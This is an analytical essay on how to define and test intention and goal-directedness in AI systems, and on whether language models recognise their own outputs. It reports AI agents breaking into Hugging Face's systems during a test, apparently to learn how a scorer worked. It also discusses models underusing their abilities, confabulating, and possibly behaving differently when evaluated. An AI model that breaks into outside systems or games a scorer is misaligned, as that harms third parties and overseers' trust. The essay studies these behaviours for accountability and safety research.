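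The definition can leave out things the agent wanted. If Bob also enjoys watching fires, and this is worth 5 to him, burning is worth 85. He would still start the fire if he were guaranteed the spectacle, but not if he were guaranteed the insurance money, even without the spectacle. Under the definition, his enjoyment is therefore a bonus and not something he intended. This seems right as an account of why he started the fire, but less so as an account of everything he hoped to get from it.

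The last refinement deals with luck. A spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. One signal never arrives, and the submarine picks a direction at random and sails into a minefield anyway. The spy wanted this to happen but didn't intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever he had signalled. To exclude such cases, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in particular circumstances, and again require the smallest set of circumstances that is enough.

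Ward and colleagues built their definition on earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who in 2018 defined what it is to intend to influence something, such as whether a patient survives. The 2018 definition also required an intended result to be possible and the best one available to the agent. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommendation algorithm that is rewarded when the user keeps watching. It recommends addictive videos, but the best result for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Under the newer definition, it intends this only when its recommendation makes the difference, which is surely the better answer.

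### What the law counts as intent

Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car by Ward and colleagues' definition, but a court might disagree. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires wanting the result, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that the person knew were almost certain. Ward and colleagues use Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent suited to algorithms. Ashton gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the plane, which is murder even though the passengers' deaths are a side effect.

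A court that relied only on the counterfactual test would therefore be too lenient. It could also test whether the agent predicted that the side effect was nearly certain. Ashton also requires that an unlikely result can still be intended. Someone who guesses a password intends to get into the account even though the guess will probably fail. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for this.

Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, people act purposely when causing a result is their "conscious object". Read literally, that standard excludes any system without consciousness, however it behaves.

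Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, worry that nobody can be held liable when an AI system causes harm through a chain of actions that no person specified or foresaw. The developer may have lacked the state of mind that the law requires, the user may have been too far removed from the decisions, and the system itself cannot owe legal duties. A test of the system's intentions could help to show whether the harm came from an aim somebody gave the system or one it formed while acting, but it would not settle whether the developer or the user should be liable.

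### Changing the situation and watching

Investigators usually can't see what a system believes or how it values outcomes. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of their definition, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. For example, if Bob plans to start a fire but puts his matches away when he hears that the insurer will pay anyway, his aim was to get the insurance money.

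Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however the situation changes, and chooses the action in question only when it is strictly better than the alternative. Investigators must also picture the situation as the system does and be able to change enough of it. Real systems will meet these conditions only roughly. If Bob burned garages out of habit, he might do it even with the money guaranteed, and we would wrongly conclude that he didn't want the money. A system that reacts to every small change would seem to intend almost anything.

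One of their cases comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the far right. Its behaviour didn't change when it was guaranteed the coin, so getting the coin wasn't, at least by itself, its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course for the coin, though during training the two would have seemed equally motivated to get it.

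Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

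In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept going if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple served as a control, showing that GPT-4 wasn't just responding to any mention of fruit.

A third test shows how the method can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. But the added sentence named the explosive in English, which may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about. Or it may have recognised this all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive. The added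 sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, without changing anything else. This is hard to do with language models, because the only way to tell them that an outcome is guaranteed is to give them more text.

These demonstrations used a handful of prompts, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether an answer's meaning had changed. A stronger test would run each version many times and compare the results with those from an irrelevant addition, as in the apple example.

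### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The counterfactual test checks whether an agent intended one particular outcome. Other researchers measure goal-directedness, which comes in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

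First they need to know what an agent with that goal would do. They don't assume that it always succeeds, since a clumsy agent can have goals too. Instead, they consider agents of every level of competence, and for each level they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option d in situation s is then:

p(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s))

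U is the value of an option according to the supposed goal, the sum runs over all the options d′, and β stands for competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably. The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

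Here n is the number of options, and the average is over what the system really does.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.69. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. Other mice score as follows:

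| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the avoiding mouse's score negative instead.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach, because success is weaker evidence of trying when many ways of behaving would succeed. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, an optimal agent's score for reaching the target fell as the target area grew from one square to four.

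A serious limitation of MEG, and of any measure based on prediction, is that it cannot distinguish between goals that always coincide. If a light always hangs above the cheese, a mouse that likes light gets the same score for cheese as a mouse that likes cheese. Telling them apart requires moving the light, as in the counterfactual test. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the goal of writing the text it writes would therefore be pointless, and the researcher has to choose some effect in the world as the goal to measure.

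### Models that don't do their best

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. (Tom Everitt is also a co-author of the previous two papers, so the three are not independent lines of work.) Their measure is:

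GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's actual result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used the abilities it showed on smaller tasks. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A random pair averages 15 centimetres, and the model should reach 17 if it fully uses its measuring skills. If its tower is 16.5 centimetres tall, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

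The study tested eight models in March and April 2025, on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but models still didn't use their abilities fully.

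A low score might also mean that a model was pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Similarly, a person who stops measuring to get home for dinner is still goal-directed, but their goal is to get home rather than to build the tower. All the models tested are now old, and the experiment left out models trained to reason at length because they kept making up the results of their actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the method would still work on them.

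*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, as it finds its way through grids drawn in text. The model chose the best next move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to a quirk of the layout.

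Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The counterfactual test could help show whether the model made the detour to get the key. If it started with the key already in hand and no longer made the detour, it would have been going there for the key. If it still went to the same square, something else was attracting it.

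They trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to read from the model's activations what it represented at each position in the grid. The resulting map was roughly right about where the model and the goal were but poor on walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on this map. Such a move may be a sensible attempt to reach a goal whose location the model has slightly wrong, much as Louis's behaviour makes sense only given what he believed.

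This is a promising way to separate bad aims from bad information, but the evidence is still weak. Some mistaken moves would be correct on a blurry map by luck, since there are only four directions and often more than one is good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map. Changing the activations affected the model's moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once. So it isn't clear that the model uses the map the probe finds.

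### Whether goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse in the earlier example may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want the cheese now or only want to claim it for later. These different goals all predict that it will go towards the cheese. The score depends on which goal the researcher writes down, so on this view it describes how well a model of the mouse fits the mouse, rather than a property of the mouse itself.

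They think looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing it as cheese.

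They are right that there is no single number for how goal-directed something is. But a measurement that depends on a choice can still be objective once somebody has made that choice. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but choosing one fixes the answer. MacDermott and colleagues make the dependence on a choice explicit by treating a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

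Many of the rival descriptions also lead to different predictions. If we swap the cheese for another piece, a mouse that wanted the original piece should lose interest. If we feed the mouse first, one that was only hungry should stay where it is. No practical test can separate all of the descriptions, but the same is true of people. As Anscombe pointed out, someone can do a thing intentionally under one description and not another, and we don't conclude that people's intentions exist only in an observer's interpretation.

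The results of Everitt and colleagues give this reply some further support. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in much the same order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only the researchers' choices, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The failure to read goals from the weights of the 1,000 networks doesn't show that goals can't be read from a network's activations while it runs, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do.

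Their objection is more convincing for groups. They imagine two mice that both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best move for each depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Most measures assume a single agent in a world that doesn't respond to it strategically, but many AI agents now work in groups. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching such groups in realistic simulations, and accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings.

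### Scoring a system's capacity for intention

Chiappetta and Mahari want something that companies and regulators could apply to a whole system before anything goes wrong. Their Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) makes no claim about consciousness. Evaluators give the system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions and take the mean. The table includes invented scores for two systems:

| Dimension | What evaluators look for | System A | System B |
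|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Behaviour organised around a stable objective | 3 | 4 |
| Foresight | Anticipating the consequences of actions | 3 | 0 |
| Volition | Starting actions that no prompt asked for | 3 | 4 |
| Temporal commitment | Keeping to a plan over time and after interruptions | 3 | 4 |
| Coherence | Steps and explanations that fit the objective | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | | 3.0 | 3.2 |

A system with a mean below 1 is at level 0. Level 1 runs from 1 up to 2, level 2 from 2 up to 3, and level 3 from 3 up to 3.6, and anything higher is level 4. Systems at higher levels should have more human supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer with little oversight. They estimate its score at about 3.0, like system A's, and suggest the lawyer should have to approve important clauses. They also think developers can lower a system's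 score by changing its design, for instance by giving it less memory so that it can't pursue a plan for as long.

The paper describes FIT as "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". Nobody yet knows whether two evaluators would give the same system the same scores, and a system might behave differently when it is being evaluated. The thresholds are provisional too. If system A scored one point lower on volition, its mean would be 2.8 and it would drop to level 2.

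Taking the mean also ranks system B above system A, even though B has no foresight. Foreseeing a result is central to intending it, both in law and in the definition by Ward and colleagues, so a high score on persistence shouldn't make up for a lack of foresight. Requiring a minimum score on each dimension would avoid this. Chiappetta and Mahari do suggest looking at the separate scores when deciding what to restrict, which is more sensible than relying on the level.

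The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises its survey of agent tests around five other dimensions, which include learning and interaction with the environment but not foresight. Dung's five dimensions of agency differ from both sets. Even a perfect version of FIT would show only what sort of system something is. It would not show whether the system intended a particular effect or action, since a level 4 system can have side effects it didn't intend and a level 1 system can do a simple thing on purpose.

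### Why AI agents broke into a company

After an autonomous system causes harm, investigators need to know why it acted as it did on that occasion. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a retrospective analysis that uses counterfactual scenarios and a numerical "intention quotient" to help decide who is responsible.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It judged that the attack seemed to be motivated primarily by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

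What agents write about their reasons is some evidence for a judgement like this, but models often leave out what actually influenced them. Better evidence would come from rerunning the situation many times in a sealed simulation and giving the agents different things in advance. The two motives predict different results:

| What the agents get in advance | If they wanted to understand the scorer | If they wanted the answers |
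|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | They break in | They break in |
| A full, accurate description of the scorer | They mostly stop | They break in |
| The answers | They break in | They mostly stop |
| An irrelevant document of similar length | They break in | They break in |

METR's judgement would have the clearest support if break-ins fell sharply after the agents read about the scorer but changed little after they received the answers or the irrelevant document. If the description and the answers each stopped the break-ins on their own, the agents were probably after a high score and would have used whatever helped. Guaranteeing them a high score should then stop the break-ins too. If only the two together stopped the break-ins, the agents wanted both to learn about the scorer and to get the answers, just as Alice had several reasons for her donation.

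The reruns would have to avoid the problem with the translated instructions. A document about the scorer might also make agents behave better because they suspect somebody is watching them, so a second control could mention monitoring without describing the scorer. The attack may have had no single motive, since some of the 700 agents may have joined only because others asked them to, so investigators should test agents both alone and in groups.

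Whichever motive was the main one, the break-in was a means to it, so by Ward and colleagues' definition the agents intended to get into those systems. Whether they intended to break into an outside company depends on whose systems they thought they were entering. If they thought the systems were part of the test, they were in a similar position to Louis, who didn't know whom he was running over. Investigators could check this by telling the agents plainly in some reruns that the systems belong to another company. If the agents then stayed out, they probably broke in originally because they were mistaken about who owned the systems. If they went ahead anyway, they were willing to break into another company to get what they wanted.

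## Whether AI systems distinguish their own outputs from imposed ones

Logs usually show which actions were an AI agent's own, but that doesn't establish whether the agent can tell. People normally know whether they moved or somebody pushed them, and this may be partly because of a comparator, a mechanism that checks the predicted sensations of a movement against the actual ones. Engineers have built comparators into robots, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can tell text they wrote from text that someone else put in their turn.

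### Robots that predict their own movements

A robot's motors make noise, which makes it harder for the robot to hear other sounds. Georgie and colleagues describe a robot that used a forward model to predict this noise and damp it. The damping worked better when the robot itself was moving than when it stayed still and heard a simulated robot move.

Lang, Schillaci and Hafner did something similar with vision, in a study that the same review describes. A humanoid robot moved its arm while a neural network learned to predict, from the robot's joint positions and motor commands, what the robot would see. The researchers then compared these predictions with what the robot actually saw. The errors were larger when a person moved in front of the robot than when the robot watched only its own arm. The robot could also use the predictions to remove its arm from the picture and keep objects behind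 the arm in view.

Researchers have to infer that people have a comparator, but in this study they built one, which makes it a good test of what a comparator can show about agency. The robot has a simple form of action ownership, since it registers which changes in the picture fit its own commands. But it would do this just as well if someone played a recorded list of random commands through its motors, because the commands would still reach the forward model and the predictions would still match. A working comparator is therefore evidence that a movement followed from the robot's commands, but not that the commands served any aim.

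A robot that copes well with the effects of its own movements need not have a comparator either. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes a simulated robot whose motor activity interfered with its light sensor. The interference was simple enough for the robot's controller to predict fully, but the study found that such robots could also succeed without predicting it.

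Engineers sometimes use psychologists' terms to describe what these systems compute. Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, report that their simulation correctly attributes a "sense of agency" to its own actions. Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, gave a simulated agent a "sense of control" that depends partly on how accurate its predictions are, but they don't claim to model subjective experience. Georgie and colleagues point out that the only judgement of agency available for a robot is the one an experimenter makes after inspecting its internal states. A language model can at least answer questions about what it did, but it may have learned from human text what such answers usually sound like.

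### Putting a word in a model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can tell that somebody else chose a word in their turn. The model read a sentence and was supposed to say what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

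The models could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" made no sense there. To test whether they also relied on their earlier activations, Lindsey changed those activations. He first recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then added this pattern to the activations at the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, but the model now often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". In one case it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from the explanation because it was so odd.

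Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and another Claude model judged whether each answer disowned the word. He compared four conditions:

| Pattern added | Where | Does the model disown the prefilled word? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Usually |
| The prefilled word | The sentence before it | Less often |
| A random other word | The sentence before it | More often than with the matching word |
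| The prefilled word | The question after it | No similar reduction |

The matching pattern worked only in a certain range of layers and worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect of the nine Claude models, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

The closest human counterpart is probably Wegner and Wheatley's I Spy experiment, in which students heard a toy named before somebody else stopped the cursor on it. In both experiments, a thought planted beforehand seems to make an imposed event look intended, but only if the thought comes at the right time. An important difference is that the students helped to move the cursor, whereas the model had no part in producing "bread".

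The experiment is good evidence that the model's answer depends on what the network computed before the word appeared, as well as on the text. This is a little closer to what Anscombe called knowledge without observation than rereading the text would be. But Lindsey calls the earlier activations "intentions" because they contain a prediction of what the Assistant will say next, and a prediction isn't obviously an intention. He suggests the model may check how likely the word was given those activations, and it could do that without any record of having decided anything.

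The planted pattern might also change what the model takes the sentence to be about. If the sentence now seems related to bread, "bread" is a sensible reply, and the model could accept the word for that reason. Lindsey checked whether models could still copy the sentence correctly. This helps rule out that the pattern replaced the text, but a model might keep the exact words and still associate them with bread.

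Lindsey cautions that the abilities he found are unreliable and that the mechanisms behind them may be shallow and narrow. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and models never encounter planted patterns in training or ordinary use. The best layer for this test also differed from the best layer for his other tests of introspection, so models may not have a single general ability to observe themselves.

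### Replications and objections

Lindsey works at Anthropic, which made the models he tested, and the two that did best are from 2025. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on these models because it requires access to their activations. Most follow-up work has therefore used open models and concentrated on another experiment from the same paper, in which Lindsey told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to notice one in 100 trials where nothing was planted.

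*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of the same ability in three open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated the finding, but its results depended heavily on the prompt, and models detected a change without reliably identifying what it was. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that have studied the question and warns that planting a pattern can make a model more inclined to say "yes", whatever the question.

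These two criticisms apply less to the prefill experiment. If models detected only that something was odd, or if any planted pattern made them more likely to agree, a random concept should have worked as well as the matching one, but it did not.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a harder objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In the planted-thought experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials that used only text to push the model towards a concept. On these trials too, four open models often said that someone had altered their activations. The prefill experiment has a similar problem. "I didn't mean to say that" and "that word was unlikely here" are usually true together, so a model that could only detect unlikely words would give the same answers.

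In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers overwrote open models' internal representation of what the user had asked. The models did not detect the change and confidently misdescribed the request in their reasoning. The study compares this with choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they didn't make after an experimenter secretly swaps what they chose. In both cases, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the person or model remembers an intention.

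In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies without changing their activations. They asked about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that the model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's turn, and asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the inserted text was, and never did so when its text had not been tampered with.

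A model that detects few insertions but raises no false alarms may have a high threshold for reporting them. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning when given the most helpful prompts, but warning models about insertions in advance also produced more false alarms. Models sometimes returned to their usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, a little like Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants, who corrected their hand movements without noticing. But a model could do this just by answering the question from scratch, without registering that anything was wrong.

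The models often relied on superficial cues. Differences in writing style made detection easier, and in one set of transcripts Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded. People also report more control when things go well, as in the game where the computer ignored players' wrong commands. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and disowned most of its successful attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can exploit such cues but lack a robust sense of which text is theirs.

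### Greater confidence when reading their own text

Asking a model who wrote a text is like asking people to rate their control. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for an implicit measure instead. They recorded the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each token, and the sum runs over every token the model could produce. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has 98% and the other 2%, it is about 0.10. If one token has 100%, it is 0.

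Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. But this may be because chat replies are easier to predict than web text. G. and Lindsey therefore had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and largest, at 0.1 to 0.4, in those with about 70 billion. To see when it arises in training, G. and Lindsey compared successive versions of OLMo-3 32B, an open model:

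| Version | Own text in the Assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| After next-token training only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After training on example answers | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher |
| After training on preferences between answers | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

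The effect surprisingly appeared before reinforcement learning, even though the earlier stages don't require a model to learn from text it has just produced. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the Assistant's turns makes a model more confident in those turns, so its text contains fewer surprises, which makes the model more confident still.

They found some support for this idea. A token's surprise depends on how low a probability the model had assigned it. Pushing the model's activations towards patterns associated with high surprise raised its entropy, and pushing them towards patterns associated with low surprise lowered it. This is rather like a comparator, since the model responds differently when its input matches its prediction. The obvious human counterpart is sensory attenuation.

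In people, though, the prediction comes from a copy of a motor command. The model predicts every token it reads, whoever wrote it, so equally predictable text by someone else could have a similar effect. Low entropy is therefore as much a sign that the text is familiar as that the model wrote it.

Explicit reports seem to work differently. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 attempts, it chose far fewer topics than the version without post-training, as if it had largely settled on a topic before writing. They then began its answer with "Haggis is" and asked it whether someone else had written that opening. It usually detected the prefilled opening in five of the eight subject areas tested.

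Next, the researchers replaced the keys and values stored for the request with those from a request to describe haggis. Later tokens use these keys and values to retrieve information from the request. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in the five areas that its answer was prefilled. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas, the opposite swap could make the model disown an answer it had written freely. The swaps worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report.

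The researchers also split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part related to surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The low entropy and the explicit report therefore seem to have different causes. In people, implicit and explicit measures are also only weakly related.

The swap is the closest thing to a replication of the prefill experiment in an open model, though Lindsey worked on both. It also has the same weakness, because the stored information comes from a request about haggis, and the model may be checking its answer against that request rather than against a plan. G. and Lindsey add that their models are well behind the frontier and that they used only simple prompts.

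### A mark that follows the assigned role

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, asked whether models mark their own messages internally. They placed the same text in a conversation as a message from the Assistant, from the user or from the system (the instructions a developer gives a model). They then measured the distances between the three resulting sets of activations. For the Assistant's version, they calculated:

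R = (distance between the user and system versions) / (average distance from the Assistant version to those two)

As an invented example, suppose the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from each. R is then 1/4, or 0.25, for the Assistant version and 1.6 for each of the others, so the Assistant version stands apart. Li and colleagues counted a layer as carrying the mark if the Assistant version had the lowest R in at least 80% of 75 test messages. They counted a model as having the mark if any layer beyond the first third of the network carried it.

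They also asked the models who had written the message. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it answered "you", meaning the AI, at least 10 percentage points more often for the Assistant's messages than for either of the others. The 25 open models divided as follows:

| | Recognises its messages | Doesn't recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Has the internal mark | 7 | 6 |
| Lacks it | 0 | 12 |

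If the mark and recognition were unrelated, all seven would fall in the top row with a probability of only about 0.004.

To test whether the mark causes recognition, the researchers edited it in six of the models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. They gave the Assistant's message the user's values along a few directions in each layer, changing nothing else. The rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every case. The reverse edit made models claim the user's messages more often, though sometimes only slightly. Models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about a number in the message or about simple multiplication.

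The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message stated that its writer had picked a secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it wrote the message and guess if the user wrote it. In models that could play the game properly, the edits either shifted the role they took in the predicted direction or had no clear effect.

This is strong evidence that some models use an internal mark to track roles, but the mark doesn't show who wrote a text. The researchers supplied the messages, so a model that said "you" was right about whose turn the message appeared in but wrong about where the words came from. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same answer would have counted as a failure.

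Li and colleagues compare the mark with the signal that lets a cricket ignore its own chirps. The cricket's signal comes from its command to sing, whereas the model's mark depends on labels and formatting in the conversation, which anyone with access to them can change. Qwen3.8-27B's template normally adds an empty reasoning section to the Assistant's messages. When the researchers left this section out in one control, the rate of "you" fell from 79% to 10% when the model answered without reasoning. But labels alone don't explain the mark, because the twelve models without it were trained with similar labels.

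A better human comparison may be the sense of ownership. When a machine pushes a woman's finger, she still feels that the finger is hers. The mark indicates that a message is in the model's place in the conversation, and it would presumably do the same for a prefill. Detecting that the message was prefilled would require something more like a sense of agency. Even this comparison is limited, since the mark needn't involve any experience and a model has no body for the message to be part of.

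### Which texts the Assistant claims

A model that sees a text out of context can't use a conversation's labels to tell whether it wrote the text. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human summaries and famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. It was about as confident that it had written summaries that actually came from the version of the model without post-training, so it may have been judging whether it could have written a similar text.

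The model predicts famous texts very easily but does not identify them as its own. Ease of prediction therefore can't be its only basis for recognising its own writing.

G. also had the model write summaries in 22 personas. As the ordinary Assistant, it claimed the librarian's text as its own with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although the same network had written both. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30.

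For the most distinctive personas, the best predictor of these claims was how much lower the entropy on a text was under the persona than under the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant with other personas in this comparison, but none worked as well overall. One interpretation is that the model in effect compares how likely the persona and the Assistant would be to produce the text. However, the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

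The Assistant's denial that it wrote the pirate's text is a mistake if "you" means the network, but not if it means the Assistant character. This ambiguity rarely arises in human tests of self-recognition. An actor who reads back lines he improvised as a pirate can disown the opinions and still know that he spoke the words. He remembers speaking them, and he has one body that played both parts, while the model in this experiment has only the text in front of it.

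### Why a model can't check whether it moved

When a machine pushes a woman's finger, she has sent no command to move it, and her nervous system can use the missing command to recognize that the movement was imposed. A language model may have no comparable signal, since a separate program picks each token. Suppose the network gives "bread" a probability of 0.1% and the program picks it. The network then receives the word as input, just as it would if somebody had inserted it. If the rest of the conversation is the same, so are the stored activations and everything the network can compute from them. The model can judge that "bread" was an unlikely output, but it can't tell whether the program picked the word or somebody inserted it.

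A model can therefore detect prefills only to the extent that they differ from what it would have written, and it cannot detect an insertion of exactly the words it was about to produce. A woman might also be fooled if a machine pushed her finger just as she was about to press a key, but her nervous system could in principle register the physical difference. Engineers could create a similar difference for a model by having the program that picks its tokens attach a secret signature to each one. Checking the signatures later would reliably identify insertions, but the program would be keeping the record, and the model would have to consult it much as a person might consult a video of what she did.

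AI agents that use tools get feedback that can differ from what they expected. For example, an agent that asks a program to delete a file can check whether the file is gone. G. and Lindsey note that such agents read their own text mixed with large amounts of text from files and tools, and say they don't know how the recognition they found would behave in that setting. Researchers could test this by secretly blocking some of an agent's requests, carrying out some requests it never made, and then asking it which changes were its own.
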